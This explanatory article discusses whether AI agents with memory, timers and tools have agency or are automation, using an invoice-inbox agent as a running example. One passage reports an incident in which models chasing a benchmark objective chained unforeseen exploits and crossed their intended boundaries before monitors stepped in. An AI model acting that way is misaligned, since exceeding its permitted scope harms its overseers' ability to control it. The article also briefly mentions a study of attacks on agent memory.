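# Agency, automation and autonomy in AI systems with memory, schedules and tools

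## How an AI system with memory, a schedule and tools is built

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text that continues it. Engineers usually use "AI agent" to mean a language model connected to software that acts on its output, for example by searching a database, sending an email or changing a file. Most agents start when a person sends a request and stop once they have dealt with it. In the second half of 2026, developers returned to a kind of agent that also starts when a timer goes off or a message arrives. Such an agent reads notes from its earlier runs, chooses which of its tools to use and leaves notes for the next run.

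People disagree about how to describe an AI system with memory, a schedule and tools. Some see it as a more complicated version of the automation that has run payrolls for decades. Others think it has agency, a capacity to act towards goals, because it works out what to do as it goes. Still others reserve the word "agency" for things that have beliefs, desires and intentions, or whose goals come from within. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing something about how the system is built, because what looks like one continuous assistant is several separate parts, most of them ordinary software.

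### What a language model keeps between calls

Anthropic opened its Claude models to developers in 2023. *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the original service as "tokens in, tokens out", where a token is a short chunk of text. A developer sent a prompt, the model returned a completion, and the developer's own program determined what happened next.

The service is also stateless by default, meaning it carries nothing over from one request to the next. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Using the Messages API*, a program has to send the full conversation with every request. When a user asks a tenth question, the model also receives the first nine and their answers as new input. Those answers don't have to come from Claude. A programmer can write them by hand, and the model will continue the conversation from there.

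Providers offer ways to store conversations. Anthropic is testing message threads, which keep a conversation on its servers so that each request carries only the new messages. A thread expires five minutes after its last request. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes a longer-lasting option, a conversation object with a permanent identifier that a program can reuse across sessions, devices or jobs. In both cases, a service around the model stores the text and passes it back to the model, and the conversation does not change the model itself.

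Sending the whole history back to the model each time works for a short chat but fails over weeks. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Osmani, in *Long-running Agents*, notes that even a million-token window fills up, and that performance declines well before it is full. Google's *Build Long-running AI agents that pause, resume, and never lose context* adds that a long history fills with old tool outputs and repeated instructions until the model loses track of which step it is on. It also reports that an agent resuming after three days with a huge transcript often invents intermediate steps that never happened. Anything that has to last for weeks must therefore be stored outside the model, and the system has to select which parts of it the model will see.

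### The harness and the loop

Engineers call the software around the model the harness. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on agents, lists the minimum contents of a harness: standing instructions, the available actions, the format of returned results, a policy for filling the context window and a rule for stopping. Harnesses in daily use also include memory stores, the handling of passwords and keys, spending limits, approval steps and retries after an error.

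A harness turns a model into an agent by running a loop. It sends the model a task and a description of each tool. The model replies either with an ordinary answer or with a request in a fixed format, for example a call to look up purchase order 4471. The request is only text and has no effect until the harness acts on it. The harness checks that the call is allowed, runs the tool and adds the result to the transcript. It then sends the transcript back to the model, which uses the result to produce its next reply. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool request or when the harness reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of rounds. *Building effective agents*, an Anthropic engineering post from December 2024, notes that agents are often simple to build because most are little more than a model using tools in a loop.

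Engineers say that the model "chooses" a tool or "decides" what to do next. Within the loop, these words mean only that the harness would accept any of several calls, the model's output names one of them, and no programmer specified in advance which one it would be. Whether this amounts to choosing in any fuller sense is disputed.

It is not always obvious which part of the system is responsible for a given behaviour. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) observes that harnesses encode assumptions about what a model cannot do on its own, and that these go out of date. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, tended to rush to finish its work as its context window filled, so Anthropic changed the harness to clear the context before this could happen. The agent's steady work on long tasks then depended on the harness as well as the model. The next model Anthropic tried, Claude Opus 4.5, did not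 have this habit, so the resets were unnecessary.

### One run of an always-on agent

Agents that wake on timers and messages use the same loop. Anthropic's guide *Building always-on agents* (William Hu, November 2026) describes these "always-on agents" as managing context across sessions and acting without direct supervision. Hu attributes their return to falling prices and to models that judge better when to check in with the user. Claude Opus 5.5 cost 40% less than Claude Opus 5 on typical workloads, and 78% less per solved task on one benchmark of long coding tasks.

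Despite its name, an always-on agent is inactive most of the time. Each stretch of work is called a run and takes place inside a session, the transcript of messages and tool calls. Between runs, no model is running and nobody is paying for tokens. The agent then consists of a name, some stored data and a list of scheduled wake-ups. Cloudflare, which hosts such systems, describes an agent in its *Long-running agents* documentation as existing continuously but running intermittently.

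In Laude Institute's *Headlong* (2026), an open-source harness developed with MIT, the model keeps generating thoughts in a loop even when no message comes in. The harness adds any message from a person to this ongoing stream of thoughts. Most other harnesses run the model in response to requests, and some add a timer.

Suppose a company puts an always-on agent in charge of the inbox where its suppliers send invoices. On Monday morning, a packaging supplier sends an invoice. The mail server reports the new message, and this event starts a run. The harness opens a session and loads the agent's standing instructions, the list of tools, the message and any notes from earlier runs that seem relevant. One note, from October, records that the same supplier once put the wrong month on an invoice.

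The model first replies with a request to look up the matching purchase order. The harness runs the search and returns the result, which shows that the company placed the order on the 24th. The invoice is dated the 2nd, three weeks before the order. The model can now choose among several calls, such as filing the invoice as it stands or passing the problem to a clerk. Its next reply calls the email tool with a short request for the supplier to confirm the date. The harness sends the message and reports that it was sent.

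The model then makes two more tool calls. One saves a note that this supplier misdates invoices, so its dates need checking against the order. The other sets a timer for Thursday at nine, with a reminder to check whether the supplier has answered. The model's next reply contains no tool request, so the harness ends the run and the agent is idle again.

On Thursday the timer fires and a new session opens. The model has no information from Monday except what the harness supplies, which in the invoice case is the note and the reminder from Monday's session. Osmani repeats Anthropic's comparison to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift.

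### The five parts around the loop

The guide names five parts that an always-on agent needs in addition to the loop: an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox.

The event inbox collects events that might wake the agent. Anthropic warns against letting each source of events call the agent directly, because two events that arrive together can start two competing runs, and a crash can lose an event. In the recommended design, every source writes to one durable list, usually a database table, and a background program takes events off it. The inbox tracks the status of each event and can discard duplicates, so that if the mail server reports the packaging invoice twice, the supplier doesn't receive the same query twice.

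Timers create events at set times. A timer that exists only in a running program is lost when the program shuts down, so Cloudflare stores its schedules in a database and has the platform wake the agent when one is due. Some harnesses use a heartbeat, which wakes the agent at a set interval. In the open-source harness documented in Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, a heartbeat never interrupts work in progress and waits behind any message from the user, and several missed heartbeats lead to only one wake-up.

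Either a person or the model can set a timer. *PM-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models remember to do things later, includes set-ups in which the researchers switch the heartbeat on and one in which the model can switch it on or off itself. In the invoice case, the model set the Thursday timer itself, which matters when asking where the agent's initiative comes from.

Memory consists of stored records from earlier runs that the harness feeds back to the model. Unlike the session log, which records every model call, tool call and result, memory holds only what a person or process has selected. In its managed service, Anthropic keeps the session log outside the context window so that a harness can fetch only the part it needs. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), a study of attacks on agents' memory, describes an email assistant much like the invoice agent. The assistant stays idle until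 an event arrives, then records what happened as a summary, as extracted facts or word for word, depending on the design. Later it retrieves the entries relevant to a new task. In Anthropic's service, a scheduled process named Dreaming can also review past sessions and revise the stored memories while the agent is idle.

Cloudflare's documentation describes three ways to restore a model's context after a long pause. The harness can replay the whole conversation, which is simple but uses many tokens. It can instead save a short note, before the agent sleeps, saying what the agent is waiting for and what to do in each outcome. Or the agent can keep a written plan and mark the step it has reached. Cloudflare considers this the most robust method for long-running work because the plan also helps with recovery.

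Stored notes also allow a mistake to persist across runs. If the company had entered the wrong date on its own purchase order, the note about the packaging firm would be false and would still affect every later run that retrieved it. For this reason, *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey that draws on 435 works, treats memory as one stage in a longer cycle in which the system also validates, forgets and rolls back what it has stored. An agent that resets after each task meets these requirements trivially because it has no stored notes to correct.

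Permissions determine what the agent may do. A company can write "do not make payments" into the standing instructions, and the model will probably comply. It can also leave the payment tool out of the harness, so that the restriction doesn't depend on the model's compliance. Approval steps are a middle option. One tutorial from Anthropic builds an agent that responds to failures in a computer system, finds the cause and prepares a repair, then waits for a person's approval before the repair goes in. Another shows how to cap what a session can spend. Managed harnesses also keep passwords and keys in a separate vault that code written by the model cannot reach. These measures help match what the agent is able to do to its authority, meaning what the person or organisation it works for has permitted. The two can easily differ. For example, an agent that holds the login for an entire accounting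 system can do many things that nobody authorised.

The outbox delivers the agent's work to the user. A chatbot hardly needs one because the user is there to read each reply, but an agent's run may end at three in the morning, when no one is there to read its last message. The invoice agent's outbox might send the accounts clerk a daily summary of what the agent filed and which queries are still open.

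### Workflows and agents

The invoice agent is one of several ways to do the same job, and the older ways are cheaper. Engineers now commonly distinguish them using vocabulary from *Building effective agents*, by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang. In a note written at the time, also titled *Building effective agents*, the programmer Simon Willison complained that most people who say "agents" assume that everyone else shares their definition, and he praised Schluntz and Zhang for stating theirs and keeping to it.

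"Building Effective Agents", published by Anthropic, calls all of these systems agentic and divides them by architecture. In a workflow, models and tools run "through predefined code paths", so the code sets the order of steps. In an agent, the model directs its own process and use of tools, so it determines the order during the run.

We can compare three versions of the invoice assistant. Version A is a script that opens the inbox at 7 a.m. each day. If a message comes from a listed supplier and has "invoice" in the subject line, the script saves the attachment in that supplier's folder under the date printed on it. It puts all other messages in a folder for a clerk to look at. Version A is plain automation and uses no model, so it falls outside the division that Schluntz and Zhang drew.

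Version B is the same script with one model call added. The model gives each message a label, such as invoice, payment reminder, account statement or other, and the code then carries out the steps the programmer set for that label. Schluntz and Zhang call this pattern routing and classify it as a workflow. The call is useful because the model can recognise an invoice even when the subject line reads "November, as discussed", but the model cannot add a label or a step.

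Version C is the always-on agent. It reads its notes, decides which messages matter, queries the supplier, records that this supplier misdates invoices, and sets itself a timer for Thursday.

Version A could also catch the wrong date if a programmer added a rule that compares each invoice with its purchase order and flags any that predate it. The script would apply that rule more reliably than a model would. The versions differ in when the response was worked out. In versions A and B, someone foresaw the problem and wrote the response into the code, whereas version C put its response together during the run (look up the order, write to the supplier, check back on Thursday), using tools that the company had supplied for general use. The schedule does not distinguish the versions, since version A also runs every morning.

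Schluntz and Zhang, writing for Anthropic, recommend the simplest solution that works. They suggest workflows for well-defined tasks and agents for tasks where nobody can predict the number of steps. They warn that agents cost more and that errors can compound from one step to the next. Many accounts departments would therefore do better to stop at version B.

The boundary between workflows and agents is also less clear than the definitions suggest. In one pattern from the post, a central model breaks a task into subtasks and hands them to other models. Schluntz and Zhang class this pattern as a workflow, even though the subtasks depend on the input and no one lists them beforehand. In Version C, the model directs its own steps, but the inbox, timer service and permissions it works within are all fixed code. The agents described in 2024 began their work with a command from a user or a discussion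 with one. Always-on agents often begin with neither, so the term now also covers systems that the original description left out.

### Why the whole system is the thing to assess

If the model supplies the next step and the harness supplies nearly everything else, it is unclear what a claim about "the AI" refers to. Zhu and Cai answer with a formula. The thing to assess is the configured system

S = (M, H, E, U)

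where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment in which the system operates and U the user or institution that delegates authority to it. U is the principal, the party on whose behalf the system acts. For version C, M is whichever language model the company pays for. H is the loop with its five surrounding parts. E includes the inbox, the order database and the suppliers' mail systems, and U is the company. The packaging firm does not belong in U. It receives the agent's queries and bears the cost if they are mistaken, but it delegated nothing, and Zhu and Cai keep such affected parties separate because they need their own means of complaint and remedy.

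The reason to assess all four together is that changing any one of them alone can alter what the system does. Zhu and Cai cite research on coding agents in which redesigning the commands and feedback changed performance with the same underlying model. If the invoice assistant lost its memory store, the same model would treat the packaging firm's next wrong date as the first. A different model given the same notes would probably check that firm's dates too, though it never processed the invoices that led to the note. If the assistant kept the same model but gained access to the company's bank account, a misreading that once led to an awkward email could lose the company money.

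Zhu and Cai object to the phrase "more agentic" for the same reason. People use it to mean a stronger model, a richer harness, a longer task or access to a more consequential environment, and none of these implies the others. For example, a strong model may have no authority to do anything.

They also describe agency itself as a property of the configured system, which goes further than the formula requires. One can accept that tests and safety reviews should cover the whole system and still hold that agency, if there is any here, belongs to the model alone or to the people who set the system up. Under the formula, anyone who makes such a claim must at least say which part they mean.

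### Agency, automation and autonomy

Agency is the capacity to act towards goals, and people disagree about what more it requires, if anything. Automation is carrying out a task by steps or rules that people fixed in advance. Autonomy is how far a system is allowed to act, and does act, without a person directing or approving its steps. Version A files invoices every morning before anyone arrives at the office, so it has some autonomy whether or not it has any agency.

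## The view that these systems are still automation

People who regard version C as a more flexible version A usually start with what the company supplied. The company wanted its invoices filed and its queries settled. It chose the events that would start the agent, paid for the model, connected the email tool and created the login. When version C wrote to the packaging firm, the message came from the company's address and was about its order. If the query had been mistaken, the firm would have complained to the company. Version A likewise runs on the company's schedule and uses its login, and the company has to deal with any misfiled invoice.

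### Borrowed goals, triggers and credentials

Proponents of this view argue that people supply the system's goal, the event that starts it, its tools and its credentials, and that people answer for the result. Once we know what they supplied and how the model and harness work, the argument goes, we can explain everything the system does. Calling it an agent therefore adds no facts, they say, and may lead people to blame the software for decisions that the company made.

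The Thursday timer looks like an exception, because the model set it. A defender of the argument would answer that the company provided the timer tool for its own purposes and can remove it at any time. A harder problem is that the definition of automation seems to require people to fix the steps, and nobody fixed the steps version C took. The defender has to say that people fixed the higher-level rules, which determine what tools exist, which calls the harness accepts and when the loop ends. A satellite navigation system also works out routes that no programmer wrote down, and few people would say this gives it agency.

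*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) gives one of the fullest recent statements of this view. Fenoglio, a computer scientist at University College London, describes language models with memory and tools as "advances in workflow automation". On this account, the system appears to have its own agency because people have delegated theirs to it. Humans define the objectives, constraints, success criteria and stopping conditions, and the system selects operations within them.

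Fenoglio applies this view even to systems that exceed the limits people set for them. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, models pursuing a narrow benchmark objective chained together exploits that nobody had foreseen and crossed their intended boundary before human monitors stepped in. Fenoglio calls this "unsupervised execution, not autonomy", because people set the objective, configured the permissions and answered for the breach. Fenoglio uses autonomy to mean setting one's own norms, but the models had considerable autonomy in the more common sense of acting without a person's direction or approval. The incident also poses a problem for the argument, because the objective that people set explains what the models were trying to achieve but not how they went about it.

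*Much Ado About Autonomy*, a 2026 essay, separates the two senses of autonomy. "Loose" autonomy is independence in carrying out objectives that humans chose, while a strictly autonomous agent would originate its own objectives and act on its own authority. The essay's best example is Remote Agent, software that controlled NASA's Deep Space 1 probe during a May 1999 experiment. Remote Agent worked out spacecraft commands from high-level mission goals, and when an electronics unit appeared to fail, it rebooted the unit without help from the ground. But engineers on Earth had defined the mission. On this view, timers and stored notes let version C work unsupervised for longer but don't make it a different kind of system.

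*AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) also argues that AI systems behave deterministically, and that any variation in their output comes from random parameters that developers built in on purpose. This point is weaker than the one about goals, because many philosophers hold that people could have agency in a fully deterministic world. If they are right, showing that a system is deterministic does not settle whether it has agency.

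American law gives the argument some support. Wu (2026) notes in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US common law, calls computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". In August 2026 a federal appeals court considered Amazon's claim that a shopping assistant from the company Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers without permission. The court held that the claim was unlikely to succeed because the user was the one accessing the computers, with the assistant's help. The judges observed that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", in a passage reproduced by the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026).

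The ruling is narrow, however. It depended on the assistant working through a browser on the user's own computer, and the judges left open how they would rule on different evidence. They were also choosing between the user and Perplexity, so they did not need to decide whether the software could act towards goals.

### Willison's use of the word "agent"

One can call these systems "agents" without accepting that they have agency. Simon Willison had long complained about loose use of the word, and once collected 211 definitions of it on Twitter. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) settled on defining a language-model agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The goal gives the loop a stopping point. Willison considered adding that a user must set the goal, but left this out because one model can now set a goal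 for another.

Version C is plainly an agent by this definition. But Willison holds that humans can form their own goals and intentions, act on them and take accountability for their decisions, while AI agents can do "nothing of the sort". He points out that it would make no sense to put an AI agent on a performance improvement plan, and cites IBM's warning, on a 1979 training slide, that a computer can never be held accountable and so must never make a management decision.

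Memory complicates part of this contrast. Willison mentions that a person can learn from mistakes and take responsibility for them. If a clerk tells version C that it was wrong to query an invoice, it can save a note, which may change later runs that retrieve it. But the note doesn't make version C responsible for the original mistake, and Willison's objection about responsibility doesn't depend on how capable the model is.

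### Agent talk and the mechanism

A stronger version of the claim that "agency" adds nothing is that the word makes these systems harder to understand. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, argue that the core of a language model is arithmetic on tensors (large arrays of numbers), and that words such as "beliefs" and "goals" are "interpretive glosses" on that arithmetic. They accept these words as useful shorthand but warn that using them can hide the mechanism and lead researchers to try to engineer vaguely defined mental states.

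Gardner and Baulin reserve the term "agential" for systems that produce and maintain themselves, which at present probably means only living organisms. They call systems built on language models merely "agentic", meaning that these systems give an impression of autonomous, goal-directed behaviour, which ordinary tools do not. They would presumably call version C agentic and version A a tool, but the difference is in how the systems appear to us.

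The invoice inbox example gives the warning some support. Suppose that in January version C files another misdated invoice from the packaging firm without checking it. A clerk who thinks "it forgot" still has to find the fault. The harness may have failed to retrieve the note, a clean-up process may have deleted it, or the model may have received the note and still produced the wrong call. Each fault needs a different repair. *Mind The Gap* (2026) makes a similar complaint about regulators who define agentic AI as software that "reasons" and "decides". It argues that they end up trying to govern the system's judgement calls, although code, access permissions and the limits on its connections to other software determine what it can do outside itself.

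However, permissions explain only part of the behaviour. They explain why version C made no payment, but not why it wrote to the supplier instead of passing the invoice to a clerk, since it had permission to do either. A full account of the system's arithmetic would explain that, but a full account of a clerk's neurons would presumably explain the clerk's decision too, and we don't usually conclude that the clerk has no agency. A lower-level explanation therefore can't show that version C lacks agency without some further reason to think that the higher-level description adds nothing to the explanation.

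There is some reason to think that describing a system as an agent adds something. *How to Count AIs* (2026) uses words like "want" of AI agents in what it calls a purely behaviourist sense, without suggesting that the system feels anything, because such words let people predict what the system will do. If we know that version C is trying to get a date confirmed, we can guess that it will look for another address if its email bounces, or else tell a clerk. But to predict what version A will do with an unexpected message, we have to know what the programmer wrote. So "agency adds nothing" is too strong, although a defender can reply that it adds only a handy way of predicting a system. The philosopher Daniel Dennett discusses the same issue in his work on the "intentional stance".

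*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) offers "agentic tool" as a compromise. The term describes a system that can act with some independence, without implying that it has human-like intentions or a mind.

### Agency as something people ascribe

Timaite and Castelle's *Agents without Agency* (2025), a paper at a conference on AI, ethics and society, draws on sociology and linguistic anthropology. It argues that agency is a status people ascribe to one another in particular social settings, and that agency makes no sense apart from accountability. On this view, both sides so far have been mistaken to treat agency as something that version C either has or lacks.

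Timaite and Castelle borrow a scheme from the anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman, which divides agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility covers controlling one's behaviour, designing it to accomplish something and anticipating how others will react. Accountability covers being open to praise or blame, having a right to act and having a duty to act. Timaite and Castelle applied the scheme to six definitions of an agent from 1990s AI research. All six included some flexibility, but only one included any accountability.

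Version C does reasonably well on flexibility. To assess accountability, Timaite and Castelle suggest asking users whether they would blame an agent for a failure, treat it as truly answerable, or give it a gift and expect one in return. They think these questions still sound absurd, and conclude that although people talk a lot about agents, there is little agency at present. They don't claim this is permanent, since a society can grant a machine a limited licence to act, as California has done with driverless cars, and can withdraw it.

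The account explains why people disagree about the same software. A clerk may treat version C as a colleague while the packaging firm treats it as the company's mail system. It is less clear how, on this account, either of them could be wrong. Timaite and Castelle warn that companies may encourage people to see software as an agent so that blame falls on the software. But if software becomes an agent by being treated as one, a successful campaign of this kind would seem to make it an agent. They answer that people must ascribe accountability consistently, or the law must enforce it. Advertising could not easily meet that standard, but version C's agency would still depend entirely on how others treat it.

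### An agent or just a program?

The dispute is older than language models. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) tried to settle it with a definition. They proposed that an autonomous agent is part of an environment, which it perceives and changes over time in pursuit of its own agenda, and that its actions affect what it perceives later.

Franklin and Graesser's standard example of a mere program is payroll software. It takes in data and produces payments, but its output does not normally affect its later input, and it runs once and then "goes into a coma" until something calls it again. Version A is close to this. Version C fits their definition better, because its email to the packaging firm prompts the reply it reads on Thursday. Version C is also inactive between runs, but it can schedule its next run. Franklin and Graesser saw that this might matter,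 and asked whether a looser definition from IBM would cover a payroll program that called itself on a certain day of the month.

Two of their decisions count against the argument from borrowed goals. First, they allowed an agent's "own agenda" to consist of goals that someone else designed into it. Second, they noted that "agent" can mean either one who acts or one who acts in place of another with permission, and that the second kind must still act. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) calls this second kind "agent-for", meaning one that serves somebody else's purpose. So version C could work for the company and still act.

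The definition also admits a thermostat, which senses the temperature and switches the heating, changing the temperature it senses next. Franklin and Graesser accepted this, placed the thermostat at the low end of agency and conceded that their class was probably too large to be useful. Defenders of the automation view can fairly say that if a thermostat qualifies, it means little that version C does too. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) reports that many researchers now treat being "agentic" as a matter of degree. Franklin and Graesser had also listed properties that only some agents have, including learning from experience and being "flexible" (acting in ways that are not scripted), both of which a thermostat lacks.

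### Employees, animals and small children

Before the company installed version C, a clerk may have handled the same inbox. The clerk's goals, working hours, software and login also came from the company. If borrowed goals and credentials ruled out agency, the clerk would have had no agency at work either. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), quoting an older phrase, calls this kind of delegation an "ancient device for getting business done". The company would usually have answered for the clerk's mistakes as well, since the law makes employers liable for what employees do at work, a rule that the law firm Jones Walker mentions in a discussion of AI and legal intent.

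The comparison also limits how broadly "automation" can be defined. If choosing a system's tools, permissions and stopping point counts as fixing its rules in advance, then a clerk who follows the company manual also counts as automation.

The obvious reply is that the clerk brings things to the job that the company didn't supply, having agreed to do the work, wanting the wages and being able to resign. *AI Agents are not ready* points out another difference. In the standard legal picture, a human agent owes undivided loyalty to one principal, whereas separate companies may train, host and build the parts of an AI agent. These differences are real, but they support a different objection, that version C has no goals of its own underneath the delegated ones. That objection needs its own defence, because it no longer relies on delegation to rule out agency.

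The argument from accountability has a similar weakness, because something can be an agent without being responsible for what it does. A two-year-old who pushes a chair to the counter to reach the biscuits is acting towards a goal, but the parents answer for anything the child breaks. Young children and animals are not morally responsible for what they do on what Brey (2014) calls the standard conception of a moral agent, but *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that infants and complex sentient animals still count as intentional agents. Something can also be held responsible without being an intentional agent, since courts hold corporations liable although, as Jones Walker observes, corporations have no minds.

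Fenoglio answers that the relevant kind of agency is normative. Having it means holding a position among people who can challenge one's commitments and impose sanctions for breaking them. No behaviour, however sophisticated, can show that a system holds such a position, and Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give it one. The view is consistent, and it is hard to see how version C could owe the packaging firm an apology. But this question is narrower than whether version C can act towards goals, which a toddler can do without holding such a position.

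The argument holds up mostly as a claim about responsibility. The company chose the tools and permissions, and it is responsible for a mistaken query whether or not version C has agency. The argument also shows that an assigned purpose, a schedule, a login and unsupervised operation can't be enough for agency, because version A has all of them too. If version C has agency and version A does not, the difference must lie in what happened after the invoice arrived, when the harness would have accepted several different calls and nobody had specified which one the model would make.

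## The view that choosing a course of action at run time is agency

Some computer scientists and philosophers think version C has agency because it worked out for itself how to handle the packaging firm's invoice, even though the company gave it its goal and tools.

The computer scientist Ian Foster makes the fullest recent case for this view in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026). He summarizes it as "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". A process is a running program, and its code mostly determines in advance what it will do. On Foster's account, an agent works out what to do as it runs.

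### Executing a policy and generating one

Foster starts from four properties of AI agents. They persist over time, act without waiting for a request, pursue goals, and work in open environments, where they have to interpret what they find because they have no complete model of the task. Foster admits that older software has each of these properties too, and that some of it seems to have several.

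One example is an operator in Kubernetes, which is software for managing clusters of computers. An operator is a program that keeps part of a cluster in a state its owner has specified. If the owner asks for three copies of a web server and one crashes, the operator starts another. It runs for months, acts without being prompted and works towards a desired state. But a developer decided in advance how it should respond to each kind of departure from that state.

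Foster defines a policy as a rule that links observations to actions. The operator executes a policy that someone wrote beforehand, while an agent generates its own during the run, using its goal, memory, observations and tools. Foster groups automated trading systems with the operator because analysts define the strategies they follow. Adaptive controllers also belong in this group because they adjust settings within a fixed formula.

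The difference is one of degree. Foster describes a continuum from a fixed procedure, through a parameterised policy and then a planner, to an open-ended policy generator. With each step, the designers decide less of what the system will do, and more is decided at run time. Foster reserves the word "agency" for the far end, where most of what the system does is decided at run time.

Version A is a fixed procedure. Version B is closer to a parameterised policy, because the model's label varies but only selects which of the programmer's branches to run. A satellite navigation system is a planner, since it works out routes on a map its makers supplied. Version C is at the far end of this range.

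If version B has four labels, it has four possible courses of action, and the programmer has read all of them. In version C, a harness with only ten tools allows 10⁵, or 100,000, different sequences of five tool calls, before we count the different emails the model could write. Most of those sequences would be useless, and the model has to find one that isn't. An agent's tools, permissions and computing power still restrict what it can do, and Foster doesn't suggest otherwise.

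This affects how a company can check its software. It can test version B before installing it by sending a message down each branch. The course of action that version C took on Monday did not exist until Monday, so the company can only test the generator that produces such courses of action. Foster therefore recommends enforcing the most important limits outside the generator, as the company does when it leaves the payment tool out of the harness.

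### The four parts of Foster's definition

Foster defines an agent by four components, written (G, Π, M, E). Two of these letters have different meanings in Zhu and Cai's formula for a configured system.

G is the goal specification, which may be incomplete and may change. For version C it is something like "get the suppliers' invoices filed and any queries settled". Π is the policy generator, which for version C is the language model running in its loop. M is memory, the accumulated state that persists across interactions and influences later behaviour, such as the note about misdated invoices. E is the environment interface, the set of actions the agent can take and observations it can receive. The list omits authority because Foster treats it as a relation between the agent and its principal.

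We can write the generator's job a little more exactly. Let H be the set of possible histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions so far, and let A be the set of actions that E makes available. Given a goal and a memory, Π produces a policy

π: H → A

which assigns an action to each history. On Monday, the history included an invoice dated the 2nd and an order dated the 24th, and the action was an email to the supplier. Π can replace π at any point, for instance when Thursday comes and the supplier hasn't answered. Foster offers the definition as a way of dividing up the subject and leaves a full formal model to later research.

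The Kubernetes operator doesn't meet the definition because it has no Π. It has a desired state to maintain and a set of actions for maintaining it, but a developer supplied its policy. A stateless language model has something close to Π, since it may write an excellent plan when asked how to deal with a misdated invoice. It doesn't meet the definition either, because it has no memory and doesn't pursue a goal from one interaction to the next. The harness around version C supplies both the memory and the continuing goal.

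The memory requirement is harder to defend than the rest. Suppose the company wiped version C's notes every night. On Monday it would still look up the order, find the problem and write to the supplier, without anyone having specified those steps. On a strict reading of Foster's definition, it would no longer be an agent, because nothing would persist between runs. Yet a person with severe amnesia can still make a cup of tea, and we would normally call that acting towards a goal. Lasting memory seems to extend what an agent can do over time, but a single purposeful run probably doesn't depend on it.

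### Older planners and fixed functions

Computers were generating plans long before language models existed. A classical planner takes a starting state, a goal and a list of actions with their effects, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal. Remote Agent, the spacecraft software, was making its own plans in 1999. If producing a course of action at run time is agency, then software has had agency since at least 1999, and version C is not unusual in having it.

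Foster replies that a planner depends on a model that engineers built for it beforehand. To handle the invoice inbox, a planner would need a formal description of states such as "invoice dated before its order", and of the exact effect of sending a query. It could then search for a plan within that description. Version C had only some tools with short descriptions and a message in ordinary English. It had to work out that the date mattered and that an email to the supplier might settle it. According to Foster, a planner's hard problem is the search, while an agent also has to decide which facts and actions are relevant.

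This shows why version C can do jobs that a planner can't, but it is less convincing as a reason to deny that planners have agency. Remote Agent also took steps that nobody had written down, and it would be odd to deny it agency because its engineers had described its world more thoroughly. Foster is also slightly inconsistent about such systems, listing autonomous spacecraft among the machines that follow predefined plans but later accepting that Remote Agent made its own plans.

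Foster draws the line there because the paper proposes agency as a category for computer scientists who need to design budgets, permissions and oversight, and they have most trouble with systems whose behaviour nobody could model in advance. Someone who only wants to know whether a system acts towards goals has less reason to exclude planners. The continuum allows for this, since a planner can have less of what version C has.

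The other objection is that the model's response to every possible input, or at least the probability of each response, was settled before the invoice arrived. Training fixes a language model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and version C's model had the same parameters on Monday as on Thursday. On this argument, version C executes a fixed policy just as the Kubernetes operator does, and the only difference is that its policy is much larger.

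Foster accepts that a trained model is a fixed function when it runs, but replies that the system still put together a course of action to suit the goal. Its designers never had to list the relevant behaviours or describe how the task works.

The notation shows how much this reply has to carry. We can rewrite any generator as one large policy that takes the goal and the memory as extra inputs:

π*(G, M, h) = Π(G, M)(h)

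where h is the history so far. Both sides give the same action in every case, so mathematics alone can't tell a generator from a big enough policy. The distinction has to rest on when someone or something worked out the response. A developer did so in advance for the operator, and the model did so on Monday for version C.

That is a real difference, but it isn't sufficient for agency. A pocket calculator can multiply two numbers that nobody has multiplied before, yet it has no goals. Defenders of this view still have to explain what makes a newly produced sequence of steps the pursuit of a goal.

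### Adapting when an action stops working

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), by Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues at IBM Research, defines "functional agency" by three conditions. The system must use information from its environment to generate actions directed at an objective. It must have an outcome model, which represents how actions relate to outcomes. It must also adapt when this relation changes, adjusting its behaviour in a way that maintains or improves its performance.

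The idea comes from earlier work by Kenton and colleagues, who define agents roughly as systems that would act differently if they knew their actions had different effects. A thermostat is an agent under Franklin and Graesser's definition but not under this one. If an electrician wired a thermostat backwards, so that its signal for heat switched on the cooling, it would keep making a cold room colder.

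Suppose the packaging firm stops reading email and takes queries only through a form on its website. If a programmer had given version B a branch that emails suppliers about wrong dates, it would keep sending emails that nobody reads. Version C could read the automatic reply, use the form if it has a web tool, and otherwise tell the clerk. Its behaviour depends on what its actions achieve, which is a good reason to say that it is trying to get the date confirmed.

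Functional agency also comes in degrees, on three scales. Actions may depend only on the latest observation, on a summary of the situation so far, or on flexible knowledge and beliefs. For the outcome model, Miehling and colleagues use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, which goes from correlations to the effects of interventions and then to what would have happened if one had acted differently. Adaptation can mean responding to context, changing one's own parameters, or reflecting on one's strategy and replacing it. A robotic gripper that adjusts its grip when a finger becomes less responsive is at the middle level of adaptation, and humans are at the top of all three scales.

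In 2025, Miehling and colleagues rated language models fairly low on functional agency, with an outcome model that holds only correlations between prompts and responses. That rating applies to the model alone. Version C can also send an email, see what comes back and use the result in its next step. Miehling and colleagues argue that a whole system can have more functional agency than its parts.

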